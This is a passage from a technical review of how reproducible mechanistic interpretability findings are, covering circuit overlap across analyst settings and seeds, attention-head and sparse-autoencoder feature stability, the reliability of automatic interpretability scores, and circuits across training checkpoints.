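These results are consistent with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. They didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts, and the sentence patterns in that task are different grammatical constructions rather than rewordings of one sentence. They also compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and two such averages can agree even if the circuits for single prompts differ.

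An averaged circuit depends on the mix of sentence patterns in the dataset. Suppose one connection scores 1 on the first pattern and 0 on the second, while another scores 0.55 on both. With equal numbers of each pattern, the first connection averages 0.5 and ranks lower. If 60% of the prompts follow the first pattern, it averages 0.6 and ranks higher, even though neither connection's scores contain any noise.

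Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word a task in endless ways. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping this would force one circuit to serve every pattern, but found no clear evidence that it did. But a modest number of circuits might still cover much of a task. Their verb-agreement data contained 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version, and these fell into only two groups.

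Wu and colleagues are less worried that a circuit's faithfulness varies from prompt to prompt. They consider this variation largely benign because most of it comes from dividing by a small gap.

### How much depends on the analyst's settings

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed the settings one or two at a time and compared each circuit with a reference circuit, the one most typical of the set. On the later-year task, one combination gave a circuit of ten connections, only three of which were in the reference circuit of 28. The Jaccard index was 0.086, though two circuits of these sizes could have reached at most 0.36. On the indirect object task, the circuit from another variant of EAP shared one connection with the reference, giving an index of 0.071.

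The circuits' error rates were too similar to help choose between them. The circuits disagreed with the full model 20% and 19% of the time on the later-year task, and both disagreed with it 69% of the time on the indirect object task.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the circuit. When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuits they found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise. Weak noise shows which connections respond to a small disturbance, and strong noise may involve others, so this variation isn't necessarily a fault in the method.

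For GPT-2 small on the later-year task, the researchers also varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits. The circuits were quite different from one another. Only 94 connections appeared in at least 30% of them, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. But just 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, so all the circuits left out the same 98% or more of the network.

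Analyses can disagree even when the scores are identical. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, took graphs of connected features in two small language models and pruned each graph in nine ways. The mean overlap was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose settings that prune different parts of the graph, so the results of two analysts with similar habits would probably overlap more.

Across a larger set of 25 settings, connections that survived every time had about 70 times the mean influence of those that survived only once. This is partly by construction, because pruning removes connections with little influence. Activation patching gives better evidence that the surviving parts matter. Parekh copied the activations of the features in the consensus circuit from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer 57% as much as copying the features from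 all versions of the circuit did. Copying the same number of random features shifted it 20% as much.

### 15,840 ways to analyse one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran the largest test of how analysts' choices affect the circuit they find. The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would produce the same documentation from the same model. The study covers only GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Following an analysis plan fixed in advance, Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the discovery method, the type of corruption and the metric for judging a circuit. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 (48%) produced a circuit that met the study's threshold.

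Pairs of these circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.14 and a median of 0.04. For comparison, two random circuits of 200 connections, the median size, would have an index of about 0.003. The low median doesn't show that the analyses found unrelated parts of the network, because the circuits varied in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. In about 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, which limits the index to 0.04 at most, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

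Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of where in the network it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it is sparse, moderate or widely distributed. Two combinations of settings led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement described a distributed circuit in the early layers (41%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28%).

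The statement includes the circuit's size, so statements about circuits of different sizes often differ for that reason alone. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.46% of pairs, against 42.30% for random circuits. These percentages measure disagreement between statements, not between sets of connections.

Circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 connections lower both rates, because they always led to the same statement whether they were random or not. Without them, the rates are about 45% and 70%. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones at every size up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, random circuits were more consistent, because large random circuits spread over nearly the whole network and so almost always lead to the same statement. The useful comparison is therefore between small circuits, where the discovered ones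 clearly carry information about the model.

Fixing the metric for judging circuits reduced disagreement the most, from 73% of pairs to 59%. Fixing any other single choice reduced it by at most about three percentage points, and fixing the sample of prompts reduced it by only 0.1. The effect of the sample may look small here because the statements are so coarse. A circuit can stay mainly in the late layers even when many of its connections change.

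### Do different circuits do the same job?

Two circuits can share few connections and still work equally well, for instance if the model has several routes for the same information. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in five Pythia models with a copying task, where the model has to continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They searched for circuits with ACDC, a slower method that tries removing connections and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output. They repeated the search three times for each of four groups of words, from rarer to more common, and for a mixture.

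In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group of words. But a circuit from one sample was about as accurate on another sample as on its own. The ratio of the two accuracies averaged between 0.99 and 1.02 in every model. The connections that appeared in at least three of the five word conditions alone reached nearly the full circuit's accuracy in all but the smallest model. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size.

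A weak model can have a more repeatable circuit than a strong one. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, was the only one that struggled with the task, at 30 to 67% accuracy. Its circuits overlapped the most between repeated searches, with a Jaccard index of 0.80, while the largest model's overlapped the least, at 0.39. This is partly because the smallest model's circuits kept about 31% of its connections, compared with 3% for the largest model's. Two random circuits would have an index of about 0.18 if each kept 31% of the connections, and about 0.01 if each kept 3%.

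EAP-IG and ACDC gave quite different circuits for the copying task, with overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60. But when EAP-IG's circuits were the same size as ACDC's, they recovered at most about 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. The low overlap was therefore measured between ACDC circuits that work and EAP-IG circuits that mostly don't, so it is poor evidence that a model has two equally good circuits.

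Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. In the GPT-2 study, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

However, a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the lowest accuracy was about 51%. If the circuit only had to prefer one of two names, that is chance level, and there is no reason to expect two such circuits to agree. The highest accuracy was 95%, with agreement reaching 92%. Kappa stayed below 0.05, so even the most accurate circuits made their few mistakes on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly compared circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Different circuits can apparently do a task about equally well without making the same errors.

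A single search can find parts of the network that matter for a task, but the circuit it finds is usually one of several that would work. Repeating the search helps to find the parts these circuits share. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that appeared in most of their repeated searches, accuracy rose by about five percentage points.

The remaining differences matter more for some uses than for others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) turns circuits in Gemma-2-2B into steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to make it less toxic or less sycophantic. Across two samples of examples, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 respectively. Each vector averages over many features, so swapping a few connections hardly changes it. The differences matter more to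 an auditor who wants to know which connections the model relies on, because that requires identifying individual connections rather than averaging over them.

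## What changes when the model or the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed?

To find out whether a mechanism is specific to one model, a researcher has to retrain the model with a new seed and look for the mechanism again.

Matching the parts of two models trained with different seeds is hard because the numbering of those parts is arbitrary. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model does. The third head in layer 5 of one model therefore has no special relation to the third head in layer 5 of the other.

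*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five senses in which two models could have the same mechanism. The mechanism's parts could do the same job in both models, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. Two models can easily match in only some of these senses.

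### Matching attention heads between retrained models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 kinds of GPT-style model from scratch. They used 50 seeds for each of the 24 kinds with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds for each of the other two, which were 12-layer versions of GPT-2 small.

For every token in a prompt, a head divides its attention between that token and the earlier ones. The researchers used the resulting table of attention scores to match heads between models:

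1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts and record each head's attention table for each prompt.
2. Compare a head in the first model with every head in the same layer of the second, using the cosine similarity of their tables averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the best match.
4. Repeat this with all the other retrained models and average the results.

In symbols, the stability of head h is

S(h) = average over retrained models of [ max over heads h′ of cos(A_h, A_h′) ]

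where A_h is the attention table of h and the cosine is already averaged over prompts.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had a wider gap between their most and least stable layers, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was usually near the middle. When the researchers let a head match any head in any layer, the scores rose slightly but the pattern across layers stayed the same.

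A stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads reappear, because even very different heads have a similarity above zero. Attention is never negative, and the first token can only attend to itself, so all heads have at least that in common. If every token after the first attends only to itself in one head and only to the previous token in another, the heads' similarity in a prompt of n tokens is 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. This may partly explain why stability fell sharply as the researchers lengthened the prompts from five to 50 tokens.

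Redundancy among heads also affects the stability scores. Heads in the early and late layers tended to resemble the other heads in their layer, while those in the middle layers were the most distinctive. A head that resembles the rest of its layer will have a good match in almost any retrained model, so the first layer's high stability may partly reflect a lack of variety. Comparing each head's score with its similarity to the other heads in its layer would help to measure this effect.

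How stable heads are across seeds depends partly on the training recipe. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine what a head attends to, tended to be less stable. The researchers therefore trained half of the models with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and in all the attention-only models, and it barely affected how well the models predicted text.

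The residual stream, the running total for each token that every layer reads from and adds to, was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues compared it between models using CKA, which measures whether inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, ignoring any rotation of the activations. This test is less strict than looking for one particular head, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale. The result is still plausible, because heads can divide the computation differently and add up to much the same total.

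Unstable heads may still be important. When the researchers switched off heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in earlier ones, but the correlations were small and noisy.

Retrained networks can differ in the algorithm they learn as well as in which head does what. A well-known example from 2023 involves small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks treated the numbers as angles and added them, while others represented the numbers as points on a circle, averaged them, and computed the answer from the midpoint's position. Both algorithms gave the right answers, and small changes to a network's design or initial weights could determine which one it learned.

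### The same timing in different places

Most seed studies of larger language models use the runs that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released with *PolyPythias*. They retrained Pythia with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, giving ten runs per size including the original. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is shuffled and cut into sequences.

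Trott used nine seeds at each of four model sizes to study previous-token heads, which attend to the token immediately before. These heads appeared around step 1,000 in all the models. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best previous-token head attended to the previous token. The larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

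The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Trott concludes that the timing of previous-token heads is systematic but their location is not.

The evidence on timing is somewhat coarse because only a few of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000. Also, any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will be highly correlated. The study measured where heads attend but did not test what the model uses them for.

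In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds of a three-million-parameter model by mapping tokens according to how each attention head affects their prediction. Tokens of a similar kind, such as numbers or word endings, tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four models.

The information researchers can decode from a model is also fairly consistent across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, names and sentiment. For a given model size, the probes improved along similar paths with every seed. But they trained a new probe for each model, and a new probe can find the information wherever it is stored, so the result provides little evidence about whether two models store it in the same directions.

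In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the training loss suddenly spiked and the final accuracy was unusually low. An analyst who picked one of the ten at random would have a one in five chance of studying an atypical model. Statistics of the weights distinguished these two runs long before their accuracy did, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably from those statistics.

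### Do retrained models give the same answers?

Two models with similar accuracy can disagree on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare the multiple-choice answers of each new run with those of the original run of the same size. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, even though accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the early models agreed because they started out choosing the same wrong answers.

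Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found something similar in the probabilities that models give to the next token. They compared five seeds at each of the five sizes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that two models give to token w, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the models' predictions are identical.

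They identified four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the models become much more alike as they learn how common each token is, regardless of context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start using context and move apart.
- After that, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

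The models' predictions improved throughout, so models can get better while becoming less alike. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to continue with "tea" or "coffee". At first, two models give each word 25%. Later, one gives 70% to "tea" and 25% to "coffee", and the other does the reverse. Both are closer to the true probabilities, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to about 0.46.

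How much models trained with different seeds come to resemble each other depends heavily on their size. The smallest models barely became more alike in the last phase of training and finished about as far apart as they were before training. Models also differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the". On rare tokens, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start.

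Agreement between seeds isn't good evidence that the models have learned much, because these models agreed most when they had learned little beyond the frequency of each token. An explanation of how a small model predicts a rare word may apply only to one training run. If two models give different probabilities, their computations must differ somewhere, but the divergence compares only outputs, so it can't show whether models that agree use the same mechanism.

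### Retraining only the autoencoder

When the language model stays frozen and only the sparse autoencoder gets a new seed, any change in the features comes from the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both, so the autoencoders differed only in their initial weights.

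Features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs all the features one to one to maximize total similarity. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between seeds, and the share was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine seeds on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

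Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on a test of how well descriptions identify texts that activate a feature. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

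Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* what distinguishes the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a feature with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 0.75.

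About half of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Individual unstable features mattered less than stable ones. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. The researchers more than offset this difference by removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage, both to the autoencoder's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when that reconstruction replaced the real activations.

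Unstable and stable features also had different kinds of descriptions. Among features whose descriptions scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar phrases. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 new descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

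### Two sets of axes for the same plane

The unstable features could be noise or different descriptions of the same thing. For example, suppose some of a model's activations lie on a plane, like points on a map. One autoencoder might learn to describe them with the directions east and north, and another with north-east and north-west.

The first autoencoder describes the point one unit east and three units north as 1 × east + 3 × north, and the second describes it as 2.83 × north-east + 1.41 × north-west. Both descriptions are exact and use two features. An analyst who compared the features one by one would find no matches, even though the two pairs of features span the same plane.

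Sparsity is meant to settle which axes are right, but whether it favours one set depends on the type of autoencoder and the data. If most of the points lie due east or due north, the first autoencoder needs only one feature for each of them and the second usually needs two. A TopK autoencoder limits the number of active features but has no penalty for using a second one within that limit. Older autoencoders instead penalise the total strength of their features. For a point three units due north, the total is 3 with the first set of axes and 4.24 with the second, so the penalty favours the first. This may help explain why autoencoders with that penalty are more stable. If the points are spread evenly over the plane, neither set of axes has an advantage.

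In the map example, each feature has a similarity of 0.71 with its nearest counterpart, so all of them would narrowly pass a matching threshold of 0.7. Features can differ more in higher dimensions. In four dimensions, the second autoencoder can learn four perpendicular axes that each have a similarity of at most 0.5 with every axis of the first, so none would match.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspace the autoencoders learned for them was much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

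The evidence from GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. The researchers computed the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one autoencoder. These directions accounted for the unstable features of another autoencoder nearly as well as the second autoencoder's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one autoencoder worked about as well on the others.

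But the shared region in GPT-2 is far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 59 to 65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for the same number of stable features. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture about 59% of the variance of any set of directions, so some of the overlap is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

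Paulo and Belrose instead attribute the disagreement to training, which can get stuck in many solutions that small adjustments cannot improve. More data would not necessarily help in either case. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree on their features if there is a single best set and training finds it. The map example with evenly spread points has no single best set, while in Paulo and Belrose's account there may be one, but training fails to reach it.

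### Why the reported overlaps differ so much

Published figures for the overlap between autoencoders range from under 2% to over 90%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports some of the lowest, for Pythia-70M. The table compares its results for ordinary TopK autoencoders with those of the other two studies.

| Study | Language model | Features | What has to match | Overlap |
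|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder only | about 75% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Decoder only | under 10% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |

The share of features that reappear in another run depends heavily on the matching rule. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48% of features had a similar decoder direction in another run, but only 1.7% met the stricter rule that includes the encoder. The stricter rule probably excludes fewer features in Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, where encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. Requiring one-to-one pairs matters very little. When Gerasimov and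 colleagues added this requirement, the set of matched features stayed almost the same.

Dictionary size does not have a consistent effect on feature stability across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreased as they increased the number of features. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and raised it from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

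Two studies of Pythia-160M used dictionaries of the same size, 32,768 features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 57% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so the average overlap between two runs must be at least 0.57 × 0.95, or 54%. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 42%. Dictionary size can't explain this difference. The matching rule may not be the only cause, because the studies also used different parts of neighbouring layers.

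Feature stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Early reports of more than 90% overlap on GPT-2 came from smaller autoencoders with a penalty on feature strength. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders of that type, fewer than 1% of the features were unstable.

Longer training increases overlap up to a point. In GPT-2, the unstable share fell with more training data but levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features strictly matched after five million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to those of the full version after five million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have settled.

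None of this explains the very low overlap figures for Pythia-70M, where the dictionary was the same size as in the GPT-2 study and the decoder-only rule was comparable. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing the full training recipe.

### Making features more stable

The simplest way to get more stable features is to go back to a penalty on feature strength, but this reduces accuracy. In the GPT-2 experiments, autoencoders with this penalty had 76 to 81% stable features and explained 83 to 86% of the variance, compared with 52% and 89% for a standard TopK autoencoder. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, reduced the unstable share from 10% to about 3% at similar sparsity, while explaining 88% of the variance.

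Another approach is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of many autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the combined autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It did slightly better on sparse probing and automatic interpretability, and slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features. During that training, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

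When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the autoencoder's weights, the share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed roughly 90% of the features, leaving 1,699 out of 16,384 in one autoencoder. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not compare the penalized autoencoder with an ordinary one of that size.

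The penalty also seemed to make features better for steering. Adding a feature's direction to the model's activations moved the text towards the expected concept 13% of the time, up from 6.3% without the penalty. However, only 185 of the 300 features sampled with the penalty received a valid description and could be tested, compared with all 300 without it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8%.

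A method can also produce agreement that does not come from the language model. An autoencoder with fixed features, for example, would be perfectly stable but useless. Paulo and Belrose describe a less obvious case, in which another group matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models using autoencoders released by Google DeepMind. The matches were probably good partly because DeepMind had started all of these autoencoders from the same random seed.

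When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but the features' descriptions could still score highly.

### How reliable are automatic interpretability scores?

When a feature appears in only one autoencoder but has a convincing description, the description's score is a stronger reason to keep the feature if the feature would get a similar score again.

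In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B to measure how much of the variation in scores came from different sources, under each of four scoring methods. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. They also compared different types of autoencoder.

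In every case, scoring choices accounted for more variation than the type of autoencoder. In one scoring method, a language model uses a feature's description to predict how strongly the feature responds to each token. On Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation in this score. The type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%, and its largest share in any test was 11%.

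To measure how consistently individual features scored, the researchers used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is close to 1 if each feature keeps its own score when the conditions change, and close to 0 if the differences between features are mostly noise. The most stable method overall was detection, where a language model uses the description to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Its ICC was 0.82 on Pythia-160M when only the wording of the description changed, and 0.75 when a different language model wrote the descriptions. It fell to 0.18 with a new random draw of examples.

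With an ICC of only 0.18, the highest scores are partly luck. If the average score is 0.72 and one feature scores 0.91, that feature's expected score on a new draw is 0.72 + 0.18 × (0.91 − 0.72), or about 0.75. Paulo and Belrose chose their striking examples of unshared features because those features scored high in one autoencoder while their partners scored low in the other. The scores in their study may be more reliable than an ICC of 0.18 suggests, since they tested each description on 200 texts, but choosing the extremes will still exaggerate any difference.

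Average scores are much more dependable than scores for individual features. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections of texts, including Wikipedia and computer code. For three of the four methods, though, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The finding that stable features have better descriptions on average is therefore safer than a claim about any one feature.

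The type of autoencoder accounts for only a small share of the variation in scores, but this may be because the types are about equally interpretable. Even perfect scores would then differ little between them. Similarly, an ICC can be low because the features differ little in how interpretable they are. Neither result by itself shows that the scores are faulty, but either way, a small difference in score is a poor reason to prefer one autoencoder or feature over another.

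### Which descriptions survive a new seed

Broad claims are the safest to carry over to a retrained model, such as that it will develop previous-token heads early in training or that a probe can decode parts of speech from it. Claiming that a mechanism will be in a particular layer is riskier, especially for the middle layers. In small models, even the model predictions that a mechanism is supposed to explain may change with the seed.

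Autoencoder features that reappear across seeds are the best candidates for individual interpretation. Unstable features are better described as a group, by the region of activation space they span. An unstable feature may still be a real direction in that space, but an analyst shouldn't present it as the unit the model itself uses.

An attention head found in only one model can still be essential to that model. An auditor of a deployed model can therefore rely on a finding that would not replicate in a retrained copy, as long as interventions on the deployed model confirm it. But a researcher who wants to know how language models in general do a task needs to find the same mechanism in several training runs.

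## Does an early checkpoint already contain the finished model's mechanisms?

Comparing two checkpoints from one training run is easier than comparing models trained from two different seeds, because each head can be matched to its later version by position. The third head in layer 5 at step 10,000 is still the third head in layer 5 when training ends, so researchers can check directly whether a head that does a job early on still does it in the finished model.

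### The same algorithm in different heads

The most encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), a study of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four simple tasks, including the indirect object task.

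They then worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model does the indirect object task. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, help detect the repeated name. A second group of heads uses this information to steer later heads away from that name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

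The researchers tested whether earlier checkpoints used the same steps by switching off the heads responsible for a step and measuring the effect on the logit difference. They divided this effect by the effect of switching off every component that could have influenced the same point in the circuit. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads. These shares stayed about the same from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

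Individual heads changed function during training. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over that function, and the model's performance held up.

This result covers only checkpoints at which the model already had all the relevant types of head. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from earlier checkpoints, where the model does the task poorly, are generally not meaningful. They derived their tests from the finished model's algorithm, so with a share of 60%, there could be another mechanism that the tests would miss. A harder task might also allow several algorithms, giving the model more opportunity to switch between them.

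Consistent circuits can appear before a model can do the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified a separate circuit for each prompt in checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, another open language model. They then measured the share of each circuit's components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the prompts. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training and declined afterwards.

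But the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the researchers could not tell whether these components mattered. Their measure of importance was

necessity = (accuracy without random components − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If a model guesses among four options, all three accuracies are about 25% and the necessity is about zero, whatever the circuit does. The recurring components may be ones the model uses for any text.

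### Finding the final heads early

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. Xu gave the models sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appeared once and A appeared again later. An induction head should attend from the second A back to B. Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if its attention to B was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

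| Model | Heads in final circuit | Tokens until about two-thirds were present | Share of training | Jaccard index, first and final circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 6 billion | 2.0% | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion | 0.3% | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 4 | 41 billion | 0.8% | 0.29 |

The first circuit consists of the heads that met the threshold at the earliest checkpoint where any head did.

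Most of the final heads appear early, but the early and final circuits overlap little because the early circuit also contains many heads that later drop out. Suppose an early checkpoint has 20 induction heads, the finished model has 12, and 8 are in both. The early checkpoint then contains 8/12 of the final heads, a recall of 67%. But the two circuits contain 24 different heads between them, including the 12 that later drop out, so their Jaccard index is 8/24, or 0.33.

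Pythia shows the same proportions on a smaller scale, with five early heads, three final heads and two in both groups. An analyst who stopped at 6 billion tokens would find two of the three final heads, along with three that would later drop out, and could not tell from that checkpoint which three those were.

OLMo's overlap was also low, but none of its early heads dropped out, so its index of 0.33 means that one of the three final heads was there at first and the other two joined later. With circuits this small, a single head changes the figures a lot. When Xu varied the threshold between 30 and 100 times the baseline, the overlap ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. Each model also comes from a single training run, so another seed might give a different amount of turnover.

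The heads that dropped out had been clear cases of induction heads. OLMoE's two strongest at its first available checkpoint scored 165 and 156 times the baseline, but only 3 and 1 times the baseline by the end of training. The high early scores are unlikely to be due to chance, because when Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions in Pythia, 99% of the scores were below about 2 at each of five checkpoints.

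### What became of the heads that dropped out

A head that stops looking like an induction head may still help with induction. Xu tested this by setting heads' outputs to zero and measuring how often the model still predicted B.

In Pythia, removing the three heads that later dropped out of the circuit lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points at the early checkpoint. Removing the same heads from the finished model did not lower accuracy. They had in fact left the circuit and become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text.

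OLMoE's two strongest early heads instead became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A to the first A. Finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction. One of these heads had fallen from 156 times the baseline to 1, but removing it from the finished model still lowered performance by 3.1 points. Removing an OLMoE head that had become an attention sink lowered it by only 0.3. Xu also removed a head that had been a duplicate-token head throughout training and had never met the threshold for induction. Performance fell by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

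A list based on attention patterns can therefore include heads that will soon drop out of the circuit and omit others that the circuit depends on. The Jaccard index of 0.29 for OLMoE probably overstates how much its working mechanism changed, because some of the missing heads had only moved to another step.

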